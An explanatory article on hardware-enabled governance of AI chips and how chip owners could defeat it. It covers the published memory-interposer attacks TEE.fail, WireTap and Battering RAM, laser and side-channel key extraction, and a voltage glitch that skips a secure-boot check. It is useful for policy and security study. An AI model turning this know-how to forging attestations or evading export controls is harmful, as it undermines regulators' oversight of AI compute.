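# Physical tampering with AI chips and whether one compromised chip can defeat a governance system

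## What governance asks of a chip, and who would tamper with it

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or B200, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Frontier AI companies typically train a system on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, according to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They explain that many proposals for governing AI start from the hardware because chips are physical objects and only a few companies can design and make the best ones, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world.

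Some of these proposals deal only with who may buy chips. Others would add a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function in or around the chip that reports on its use or restricts it. The mechanism is attractive because it keeps working after the sale, but by then the owner has physical access to the chip and may want the mechanism to fail. A skilled enough owner can open the package, read signals from the wiring, disturb the power supply or alter the circuits. How much a regulator loses when this happens to one chip depends on what the regulator was relying on that chip to do.

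### Four functions

Location verification is the least ambitious of the functions and the closest to use. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers send them through third countries, so a regulator would like to check where each chip is. Most researchers favour measuring delay. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, about 300 km per millisecond, the time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance. Shanghai is roughly 3,800 km from Singapore, so a reply from Shanghai cannot reach a landmark in Singapore in less than about 25 milliseconds. The owner can add delay to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. The think tank IAPS judged in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) that this approach is much less precise than GPS but much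 harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty such mechanisms, cites an estimate that the system would need several dozen landmarks and cost less than a million dollars over several years.

With offline licensing, a chip works fully only while it holds a valid licence, a signed permission that expires after a set time or amount of work. In one scheme that Ansari takes from the research organisation RAND, a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1% of its normal performance. Similarly, Intel already sells processors with features that stay locked until the customer pays. A more radical design, by the researcher James Petrie, scatters thousands of small security blocks over the chip, each controlling circuitry that the chip needs. Each block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400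 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%.

Metering means counting the computation that a chip performs. Several rules depend on this count. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Regulators currently rely on developers' own figures. The H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) can access them, so Ansari rates them as the weakest basis for metering against a hostile owner. A stronger proposal adds a guarantee processor, which is auditable and monitors the accelerator's instructions and data to check that it follows agreed rules. Even if every meter were perfect, somebody would still have to add up the readings, because a developer could split one large training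 run into many small jobs. Training BLOOM, an open language model, took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, and RAND's modelling suggests that a developer could disguise a run of that size as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 each.

Workload attestation requires the most from a chip. An attestation is a signed statement from a device about what it is and what software it runs. A workload attestation would also cover what the software did, for example that a given safety test produced a given result or that a forbidden dataset was not used in training. To make this credible without showing the regulator the model, designers rely on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operator. The H100 has one, but Ansari points out that confidential computing on that generation covers a single accelerator, while a frontier training run uses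 hundreds or thousands, and that Nvidia left broader support to a later generation.

### A challenge, a key and a signature

Every function that reports to a regulator ends in a message from a machine the regulator cannot see. For example, an official in Washington might want to know which firmware a chip in Malaysia is running. The official could ask the data centre's operator, but the operator might lie. Cryptography has long had a solution to this problem.

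At the factory, the maker gives the chip a device key, a secret number that no other chip holds, and certifies that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip of that model. Anyone with the public key can check signatures that only the device key can produce. The official's computer, the verifier, picks a long random number *r* and sends it to the chip as a challenge. The chip writes a statement *m* ("I am running firmware version such and such"), computes a signature *s* from the device key, *r* and *m*, and sends back *m* and *s*. The verifier checks *s* against the public key, *r* and *m*. The check fails if even one digit of the statement has changed on the way.

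The random number *r* stops the data centre from replaying an earlier valid answer. Because *r* is new each time, a valid signature shows that the holder of the device key signed after the verifier sent the challenge. If the verifier also times the exchange, it can use the same messages to get the distance bound used in location verification.

A valid signature does not show that *m* is true, because the chip's firmware writes *m* and altered firmware could write anything. Secure boot is meant to prevent this. It is a start-up check that lets a chip run only firmware signed by its maker. Code that nobody can change after manufacture checks the first piece of firmware, and that piece checks the next, until the whole chip is running. According to Ansari's summary of RAND's work, the H100's chain of checks begins with keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture, and a trusted execution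 environment on the server's main processor verifies the resulting reports.

Licensing reverses the roles. The regulator signs the licence, and the chip checks it with a public key fixed in its circuits. Stealing that key achieves nothing because it isn't secret, so an attacker has to make the chip skip the check or accept a wrong result. For attestation and location, the device key is worth stealing. Someone who has copied it can use an ordinary computer, anywhere, to answer challenges with any statement they like, and every signature will verify. The verifier cannot detect this from the mathematics. Its trust depends on physical facts about a distant chip, namely that the device key has never left it and that the boot check really ran on the circuits the maker designed.

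### When the owner is the attacker

Chip security mostly protects the person who owns the chip or pays to use it. A phone encrypts its contents so that a thief can't read them. A cloud company's hardware keeps one customer's data away from other customers, and confidential computing also keeps it away from the company's own staff. In each case, the person with the most to lose wants the protection to work.

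There are exceptions. The iPhone blocks applications that Apple has not authorised, even if the user wants them, and many multiplayer games use a security chip in the player's own computer to prevent cheating. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by the think tank CNAS, cites both as evidence that much of the technology for governing AI chips already exists. But a player who wants to cheat has limited money and patience, whereas the owner of an AI cluster may be a large company or a government, and defeating the mechanism may gain it a great deal of money or what it sees as a strategic advantage.

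Such an owner also has as much physical access as it likes. It can keep a chip in a laboratory for a year, control its power, temperature, clock and network connection, and repeat a measurement a million times. It can destroy twenty chips while learning how to open one. The designer can correct the firmware after the chip ships, but not the silicon. Nobody on site will raise an alarm, because the people who would normally notice an intruder are doing the tampering.

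Existing products do not protect against this threat, and their makers mostly do not claim they do. CNAS notes that commercial versions of these features rarely aim to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. RAND researchers, quoted by Ansari, said the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip most AI accelerators descend from.) O'Gara and colleagues conclude that governance mechanisms would have to withstand skilled attackers, potentially including states.

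### What the attackers can afford

"Adversary" here means anyone who tries to get around the mechanism. CNAS stresses that this could be a company evading a regulation, with no hostile state involved. It distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, mainly by how much the owner wants to cheat and how much it minds being caught.

In a minimally adversarial setting, the owner has some reason to avoid the rules but much more reason to stay in business. A cloud company with contracts and a legal department might mislabel its jobs, but it is very unlikely to physically tamper with its servers. A covert adversary does want to break the mechanism and may have a laboratory, but it would lose more from being discovered than it would gain. Examples are a state that has signed a treaty and a firm that needs the next generation of chips. This attacker can use almost any tool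 that leaves no trace. CNAS therefore suggests that tamper-evident chips, which keep signs of interference for an inspector to find, may be secure enough wherever there are occasional inspections. An open adversary does not care about leaving traces. If smuggled chips are in a country that admits no inspectors, no inspector will see a broken seal, so the chip would have to respond during the attack, for example by erasing its keys.

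Ansari sorts attackers by their means instead. His lowest tier consists of commercial actors who want to avoid licence fees or reporting. Their attacks are mostly logical. They modify firmware where secure boot is weak, look for mistakes in the code that validates licences, or rearrange a workload to resemble something else. Signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can counter most of these attacks. The middle tier consists of well-resourced non-state actors in permissive jurisdictions. They can buy equipment to infer a key from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, and to disrupt a licence check with a brief change of voltage. Ansari doubts that Petrie's 40,000-transistor blocks leave enough room for defences against either attack, given how much space such defences take up in smartcards and payment terminals.

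The top tier is states with laboratories for semiconductor failure analysis, where technicians can strip a chip, probe its internal wires, and cut or redraw connections with a focused ion beam. Ansari thinks that even a state could not do this to thousands of chips one by one, and that it would do better to corrupt the design or the factory so that a whole production run carries a backdoor. He therefore accepts imperfect protection, as long as tampering costs the two lower tiers more than compliance would and a state that tampers leaves evidence. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency expects to detect the diversion of nuclear material but cannot prevent it.

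This is a sensible standard, but it rests on two assumptions. The first is that each chip needs its own attack. If a secret or method obtained from one chip works on the rest, the cost of attacking thousands of chips one at a time no longer protects the governance system. Ansari also offers a judgement about the economics here, not measured costs. The second assumption is that the state fears detection. An attacker's resources don't determine how much it fears being caught. A smuggler with little money may make no effort to hide tampering, while a rich treaty signatory may be very careful to hide it. The same government can also stop hiding its tampering in the week it leaves the treaty, and from then on the prospect of inspectors finding evidence no longer restrains it.

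### Policy in late 2026

Of the four functions, only location verification is close to becoming a legal requirement. Eight representatives from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month. The bill would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

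A House committee passed a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its main provision, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require that exported chips carry a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether somebody has diverted them illegally. The mechanism need not be electronic, since periodic inspections at the buyer's site would satisfy the definition, as would location checks by ping (a short message that prompts a reply). Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that an owner who knows the date can move incriminating objects out beforehand. This is a good objection, particularly for covert adversaries, whom inspections are supposed to deter.

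In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and former chip designer who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that he recalled Nvidia's people reacting differently in private, with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster added that they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. His account became more plausible on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing must use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*,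 2026). The software covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

So Nvidia can evidently locate chips whose owners install its software and don't tamper with it. It is harder to say whether a location check would still work if the owner attacked the chip, and neither Foster's remark nor the new programme answers that question.

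The most careful recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It compared tracking methods by their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and favoured a centralised ping system, with physical inspections to follow up its leads. A trusted third party, certified by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would run the servers. CSET expects the cost to be "feasible but non-trivial" and the benefit to be real but limited, in that the system would generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns of significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. The system aims for less than proof of every chip's location, and it tolerates some tampering because a lead can be useful even when other chips report false locations.

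On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence authorization bill. The text includes the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that passage was likely within days. The text was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December, with final votes in both chambers to follow, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

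Foster wants to go further. He told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he would introduce a bill requiring licences to operate advanced chips. A system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. This would give owners a much stronger reason to tamper, because a chip would be close to useless from the day its licence ran out, whereas one that fails a location check still computes, and months may pass before anyone questions its owner.

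## Stealing a chip's keys by probing, side channels and memory interposers

An owner who wants to copy a device key can attack either the silicon that holds it or the server's memory, where secrets pass through while software uses them. Attacks on silicon have long required specialised laboratories. Attacks on server memory also seemed expensive until 2025, when university researchers carried them out with interposers that cost from under €50 to just under $1,000.

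### Probing the wires

Nvidia's H100 stores its device key in fuses, tiny elements that the maker sets once during manufacture. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced together the chip's security design from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages. They concluded that only one small security engine on the GPU can read this key. The engine signs attestation reports with a second key that comes from the same hierarchy of secrets in the silicon. No ordinary command will export the device key, so an attacker has to find a flaw in the engine or observe the key physically.

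Microprobing is the most direct way to observe the key. A technician opens the package, uncovers a wire that carries the key and rests a fine needle on it to record the voltage as the bits pass. Researchers did this to smartcards in the 1990s, when wires were around a micrometre wide. The narrowest wires in an H100 are tens of nanometres apart, far too close together for a needle, and lie beneath more than ten other layers of metal. The attacker therefore needs a focused ion beam, which can dig down to one wire and deposit a metal pad on the surface for the needle to touch. The machine typically costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, but some laboratories that diagnose faulty chips rent out time on theirs.

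Finding the right wire may be harder than reaching it. Nvidia does not publish the chip's layout, so the attacker would first have to take apart other copies and photograph them layer by layer. Every hole also risks cutting something the chip needs to start. Gu and colleagues excluded this kind of attack from their threat model because dense, multi-layer packaging makes it difficult and very likely to ruin the silicon.

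The risk of ruining a chip by opening it matters less to an owner with thousands of them. An opened chip only has to survive until the attacker has read the key.

### Reading transistors through the back of the chip

An attacker can avoid the metal layers by using light. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, and most high-performance processors sit face down in their packages, with the wiring underneath and the back of the silicon on top. Once the attacker has removed the cooler and any lid, a laser scanning microscope can reach the transistors through the back. Chip makers use the same microscopes to look for faults in finished chips, so many laboratories own one.

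To read a stored key, the attacker pauses the circuit while the key is in a register (a small store inside the processor) and makes the supply voltage ripple slightly as the laser scans the area. Light reflected from a transistor that is on varies with the ripple, while light from one that is off barely changes. The resulting picture shows which transistors are on, and therefore which bits are ones and which are zeros.

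Hardware makers had commonly assumed that a chip's complexity would protect its keys, since an attacker who doesn't know the layout doesn't know where to look. Krachenfels and colleagues tested that assumption in *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle* (2021). They used a laser to image training devices whose keys they knew, learned how the image changed with the key, and could then predict unknown keys on other devices of the same type. The method required no knowledge of the layout and worked on three hardware platforms that real products use to hold their most basic secrets.

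An AI accelerator is a harder target because its features are smaller. Even the best lenses can only focus infrared light to a spot about 0.2 micrometres across, with an area of roughly 0.03 square micrometres. A memory cell in a chip of the H100's generation takes up about 0.02 square micrometres, so a single reading mixes the signals of neighbouring cells. Registers and fuses are larger than memory cells, though, and the attacker can repeat the measurement indefinitely. The training step would also be difficult, because Nvidia sets the device keys and an attacker can't order chips with known ones.

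Today's packaging does little to block the laser. The H100's memory chips are stacked beside the processor, not on top of it, so the back of the processor is clear. Later designs may gain some protection by accident. Some new manufacturing processes run the power wiring across the back of the silicon, where the metal would block the light. Memory stacked on top of the processor would also block it.

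Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, name laser microscopes and focused ion beams as tools that could extract the keys behind location checks, and propose recognising chips by their manufacturing differences instead. To support the claim about key extraction, they cite Krachenfels and colleagues and a study of a small RISC-V processor core, neither of which involved an attack on an AI accelerator. The danger to an H100's device key is therefore a reasonable extrapolation from other chips, especially since a state laboratory that had extracted such a key would have little reason to publish.

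### Power use and electromagnetic emissions

An attacker can spend much less by leaving the chip intact and measuring it from outside. Transistors draw current when they switch, so a chip's power use varies slightly with the data it is processing. The changing currents also produce a magnetic field that a small coil can pick up. The attacker records either signal with an oscilloscope while the chip uses its key, usually many times. Suitable equipment costs thousands of dollars rather than hundreds of thousands.

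The standard analysis of a chip's power use recovers the key one byte at a time. If the chip encrypts known messages with a 16-byte key, the attacker guesses the first byte, works out what the chip would have computed from each message at some early step, and predicts which messages should have made it draw slightly more current. With enough recordings of the current, the correct guess gives the predictions that match best. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the whole key takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, compared with up to 2^128 for trying every complete key.

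The difficulty is noise. The number of recordings needed grows roughly with the square of the noise-to-signal ratio, so a signal ten times weaker needs a hundred times as many. An H100 can draw 700 watts, and the small engine that handles its device key uses very little of that. Smaller transistors weaken the signal further, and capacitors in the package smooth out the current before it reaches a probe on the circuit board. But the owner can restart the chip any number of times and record it while its thousands of arithmetic units are still idle. A coil held close to the bare back of the silicon can also pick up signals from one region of the chip, though memory stacked on top would make this harder.

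Designers can split the secret into random parts so that no single step handles all of it, or limit how often the chip uses any one key. Splitting requires extra circuitry, so Ansari doubted that Petrie's small licensing blocks had room for it. Gu and colleagues' list of published attacks on Nvidia hardware includes an electromagnetic side channel that Zhan and colleagues described in 2022. It leaked some information about what a GPU was doing, but not a device key.

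### Equal data, equal ciphertext

An AI server also contains one or more ordinary processors from Intel or AMD. These host processors run the operating system, start the accelerators and send them data. Gu and colleagues explain that Nvidia's confidential computing cannot work without them because it extends a trusted execution environment that already exists on the host.

The host's memory sits on modules plugged into sockets on the circuit board, so everything the processor stores there crosses exposed metal contacts. Intel and AMD processors therefore encrypt protected data before sending it to memory. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer.

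All three use AES, a cipher that nobody has broken, but they use it in a mode with an awkward property. In simplified form, the processor computes

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where P is a 16-byte block of data, E is AES encryption under a secret key, T is a mask calculated from the block's address, and ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit. The ciphertext C depends only on the key, the address and the data. If the processor writes the same data to the same address an hour later, the same ciphertext appears on the wires. Different data at that address always gives different ciphertext. An observer who has once learned which ciphertext stands for which value at an address can recognise the value whenever it returns, until the encryption key changes.

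Nvidia avoided this problem on the link between host and GPU. The company's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) calls it unacceptable for repeated messages to produce repeated ciphertext, since an attacker could learn about the system from the repetition. The GPU therefore mixes a number that changes with every message into the encryption. This is easy on a link, where messages arrive in order and both ends can count them. A processor reads its memory in any order, so it would have to store a separate counter for each block of memory and fetch that counter at each read.

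*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) recounts that Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption at every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the simpler encryption was meant to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The change made it practical to protect whole servers, but it weakened the protection against anyone who could reach the memory sockets.

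### From ciphertext to a device key

In October 2025 Chuang and colleagues, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small private company, demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that exploits this weakness on current servers. Their interposer sits between a memory module and its socket and copies the signals to a recorder. Earlier researchers had estimated that such a set-up would cost around $170,000, but the TEE.fail team built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment and simple tools. Theirs was also the first to work on DDR5, the type of memory these servers use.

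The interposer would be of little use without control of the operating system. Intel requires at least eight memory modules before SGX or TDX will run, and the team could watch only one channel on one module. It worked out how the processor spreads addresses over the modules, then modified the operating system to put the data it wanted where the interposer could record it. It also had to force data out of the processor's internal caches, because data that stays in a cache never crosses the wires, and to interrupt the enclave at chosen moments so that the recording matched the right step. The server's owner controls the operating system and can do all this routinely, but a technician who slipped into a data centre for ten minutes could not easily do it.

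The target was a digital signature. In the usual elliptic-curve method, the signer picks a fresh secret number *k* for each signature and publishes two numbers. One of them, *u*, depends only on *k*. The other is

v = (h + u·d) / k

where *h* is a digest of the message, *d* is the private key, and the division is carried out in arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed public number. Anyone can rearrange this to d = (v·k − h) / u. All the quantities on the right except *k* are public or easy to calculate, so learning *k* for one signature reveals the private key.

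To calculate *u*, the software has to multiply a point on the curve by *k*. It first prepares a table of small multiples, then works through *k* a few bits at a time, looking up one entry for each group of bits. If it takes four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit *k* needs 64 look-ups. Careful programmers ensure that the running time and the sequence of addresses don't depend on *k*. But the contents of memory still do, and with deterministic encryption each of the 16 possible values has its own recognisable ciphertext. The team compiled a dictionary of these ciphertexts and matched each look-up against it, which let them recover *k* from a recording of a single signing operation.

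On Intel's processors, Chuang and colleagues stole the device key, which Intel certifies for each processor. The key is held in a single Intel-signed enclave that both SGX and TDX attestation depend on, and it is used to certify the keys that sign individual reports. With it, the team could certify their own signing keys and forge any SGX or TDX report, even with no protection in place. The processor had the status "UpToDate", meaning that Intel's records showed it as fully patched and trustworthy. No firmware check had failed, because the team had not altered the chip's firmware.

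Memory interposers are attractive to a covert adversary because the adversary can remove the interposer after learning the key, and the processor shows no damage. An inspector who arrived afterwards would have to find signs that somebody had opened the server.

### Passing Nvidia's attestation without protection

The team then tried its forged reports on real services. One was dstack, a toolkit from the blockchain company Phala Network for running applications inside TDX, including on servers with Nvidia GPUs. Chuang and colleagues could present a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They passed Nvidia's attestation while running two applications, a programming notebook and a front end for a language model, outside any trusted execution environment.

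The GPU's signature in this test was genuine, and nobody had extracted a key from the GPU. A GPU report shows that a real Nvidia chip in the right state exists somewhere. The user depends on the host's report to show that this chip is attached to the machine doing the work, and the team could forge that report. A developer could therefore give a regulator a valid attestation from one server while the real training ran on another, without breaking into any accelerator.

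The team showed that the interposer also threatens two blockchain systems. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, uses TDX so that participants don't have to trust the machine's operator. A dishonest operator could use the interposer to read BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. The Secret network runs confidential contracts in SGX enclaves. The team read an application's private key straight out of an enclave, without needing the processor's device key, and used it to obtain the master key that all the network's validators share.

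The results on AMD were serious but narrower. AMD's recent Zen 5 server processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines) from reading even the encrypted form of protected memory. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) write in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a technical primer, that this feature closes the ciphertext side channel. It does so against an attacker who works only through software, but an interposer reads the wires directly and is unaffected. Chuang and colleagues used one to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, inside a protected virtual machine. They did not extract AMD's attestation key, which AMD keeps in a separate security processor on the chip. Intel's attestation key, as Sakurai points out, passes through main memory.

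### WireTap and Battering RAM

TEE.fail followed two other interposer attacks from the same autumn, both on servers with the older DDR4 memory. Its direct predecessor, WireTap, also came from Georgia Tech and Purdue. Intel (2025) describes WireTap as a passive attack that builds a dictionary matching ciphertext to plaintext. The researchers used second-hand electronics to slow down and record the memory traffic, and extracted an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

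Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with memory traffic instead of just recording it. Its interposer alters the address signals so that two addresses lead to the same physical memory. The processor blocks ordinary software from the protected address but not from the other, so an attacker can reach protected memory through the second address. The encryption doesn't prevent this because it doesn't check that the data is unchanged or recent. The researchers gained arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory with a module that cost less than €50, according to KU Leuven.

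The same group had created aliases in 2024 with an attack called BadRAM, which misreported a memory module's size to the processor. AMD responded by adding a start-up check for aliases and a field in the attestation report confirming that the check has run. A start-up check cannot catch an interposer that behaves normally until the check is over, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes in its review of earlier attacks that Battering RAM evaded such checks.

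| Attack | What the interposer does | Servers | Cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Records traffic | Intel SGX, 3rd-generation Xeon, DDR4 | Second-hand electronics | SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Redirects addresses | Intel SGX, 3rd-generation Xeon, DDR4 | Under €50 | Reading and writing protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Records traffic | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel device key, forged reports |

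Chuang and colleagues demonstrated TEE.fail on fifth-generation Xeon and Zen 5 systems. Intel's announcement of 28 October 2025, *TEE.fail*, lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. A buyer might expect a new AI server to use these processors alongside its GPUs, so replacing older hosts would not have solved the problem.

### Why the attack did not reach the GPU's memory

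According to *CloakLM* (2026), Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) and Blackwell GPUs (the B200's) both store a model's weights unencrypted in memory, so encryption does not explain why the GPU escaped. The chip restricts which code may read the weights. Encrypting them would slow every memory access too much, since the GPU must fetch the weights again for each pass through the model.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) agrees about the H100 but says that Blackwell's B100 has encrypted memory. Its researchers could not test this because no cloud company yet offered the B100 with confidential computing. *CloakLM* is later and gives a technical reason for its account, so it is probably more reliable. Nvidia's white paper describes encrypted links between Blackwell GPUs but does not make clear whether their memory is encrypted.

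The H100's packaging protects the data in its memory. The memory stacks sit millimetres from the processor in the same package, and more than 5,000 data lines connect them. There is no socket for an interposer. An attacker would have to open the package and probe those lines while the chip kept running, and would risk destroying the chip, as Gu and colleagues describe. Encrypting the data would add a second barrier, but the H100 does not do this.

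The GPU's device key is less exposed to memory interposers than Intel's, because it stays in the fuses and the security engine and never travels to a memory module. A governance mechanism could therefore check location using only the accelerator's own key, with the signing done inside the accelerator, and a memory interposer on the host could not capture that key. Workload attestation is harder to protect this way because the software that prepares the data, launches the training and collects the results runs largely on the host. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who compromises the host's protected virtual machine has effectively undermined the GPU's protection as well.

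### Outside the threat model

Intel and AMD both responded that TEE.fail is outside what their products promise to protect against. Intel said the research did not change its position on such physical attacks. In its technical note on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel cites a 2021 publication and acknowledges that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against attackers with physical access. Intel therefore declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) is brief and offers no mitigations.

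Nvidia's position is less consistent. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "protection against basic physical attacks" among the company's goals, and say that interposers on the PCIe link and on DDR memory should not be able to leak data or code. They exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" and rely on the processor vendor to protect data in the host's memory. Nvidia's goal therefore depends on Intel and AMD, which disclaim such protection. The analysis behind TEE.fail was certainly sophisticated, but the attack's low cost makes it hard to call the attack itself sophisticated.

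There is a good case for excluding physical attacks in a guarded data centre. Asad and colleagues explain that under SEV-SNP, the customer distrusts the cloud company as the operator of the hypervisor but trusts it as the physical host of the machine. The distinction makes sense even though one company does both jobs, because the two kinds of attack differ in practice. A hypervisor flaw can expose thousands of customers to a remote hacker, whereas someone with an interposer has to get past guards and cameras and open one particular server. A large cloud company would also risk its whole business if customers caught it doing this. Asad and colleagues therefore argue that the recent attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks out.

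This argument assumes that the host does not want to attack. Chuang and colleagues stress that blockchain services often let anyone join with a machine in any location, and use trusted execution environments so that nobody has to trust the operator. The problem is more acute in chip governance, because the owner whom the regulator wants to check controls the guards and cameras. Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for the market that Intel and AMD serve, but a regulator would need to add its own physical protection.

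### Repairs and new attacks in 2026

Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it could not fix the memory encryption of current processors by updating their microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip. In September 2026, Sakurai wrote that it was unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix in 2026. Intel recommends an existing integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as extra protection against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. This mode detects altered data, so it should do little against a passive interposer, which doesn't alter data.

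Researchers have therefore turned to proving who has custody of a server. In Sakurai's scheme, an organisation reads the unique identifier of each of its processors and signs a certificate for it. A verifier checks the normal attestation, then checks that the organisation has certified the identifier in it. This adds about five milliseconds. The scheme also limits the use of a stolen key, because the maker's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from. An attacker with one compromised server at home can't pass it off as a machine in a trusted company's data centre.

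Intel offers a similar scheme for its processors, and AMD can give a registered cloud company a signing key that ties reports to the company. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting location checks or lists of approved processors.

A regulator that trusted a few cloud companies to guard their machines could use such certificates to accept reports only from those companies. The certificates would not help with an AI developer that runs its own data centre, because the developer could truthfully certify that it owned the servers and then attack them. Sakurai's threat model excludes this case, since it covers only attackers who cannot physically reach the organisation's machines.

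Keys kept out of main memory can also be extracted. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May 2026, describes how researchers used only software to extract the secret seed behind the attestation key of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They exploited a flaw in firmware decryption to run their own code on AMD's security processor. Weak access controls on the fuses then let them read the seed. Because AMD derives the signing key for each firmware version from this seed, anyone who has it can forge reports that show the latest updates as installed. The H100 has a comparable design, with a key in fuses that only a small engine may read, so its owner might look for flaws in the engine's firmware before paying for a laser microscope.

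## Fault injection: making a chip skip its own checks

An owner who finds no flaw in a chip's firmware can still make it malfunction through fault injection, which means briefly disturbing the chip's voltage, clock or circuits to cause an error the owner can exploit. The equipment can cost as little as the cheapest memory interposer. The usual target is secure boot, which every governance function that runs in firmware depends on.

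### How a refusal becomes an acceptance

A processor works in steps timed by its clock. During each step, signals pass through chains of transistors, and at the next tick the registers store whatever values have arrived. When the supply voltage drops, transistors switch more slowly. If it drops for just long enough, a few signals arrive late and a register stores a wrong value, but the chip keeps running. An early clock tick has the same effect because it gives the signals less time. Such a brief disturbance of the voltage or clock is called a glitch. An attacker can also send a pulse through a small coil above the chip, which induces stray currents in the wires below, or fire a laser at the silicon, which makes the transistors it hits conduct. These methods can affect one small region, unlike a glitch, which affects a large part of the chip.

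If the wrong value is part of an instruction, the processor may carry out a different instruction or skip the original one. If it is data, the program continues with a wrong number. Most faults crash the chip, so the attacker has to repeat the disturbance until it causes a useful fault.

Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, give a typical signature check, which in outline has four steps:

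1. Load the next piece of firmware.
2. Check its signature, and store 1 if it is valid or 0 if it is not.
3. If the stored value is 0, jump to the error routine.
4. Start the firmware.

Suppose the owner has replaced the firmware with a version that ignores licences. The signature no longer matches, so step 2 stores a 0 and step 3 jumps to the error routine, which reports the failure and then loops forever. The owner restarts the chip. Step 2 stores a 0 again, but the owner lowers the voltage just as the processor reaches step 3. The processor skips the jump and moves on to step 4, which starts the altered firmware.

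Secure boot is a good target for fault injection. Its signature check comes at a fairly predictable moment after a restart, and the owner can restart the chip as often as necessary. The maker also can't rewrite the earliest boot code after sale. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a voltage glitch during the signature check as the most common physical attack on secure boot, and count it as a weakness of firmware-only governance mechanisms.

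A low success rate is not a serious obstacle if attempts are quick. Bittner and colleagues point out that a glitch that works 1% of the time and can be tried hundreds of times a second is better than one that works 10% of the time but can be tried only three times a second.

### AMD's security processor

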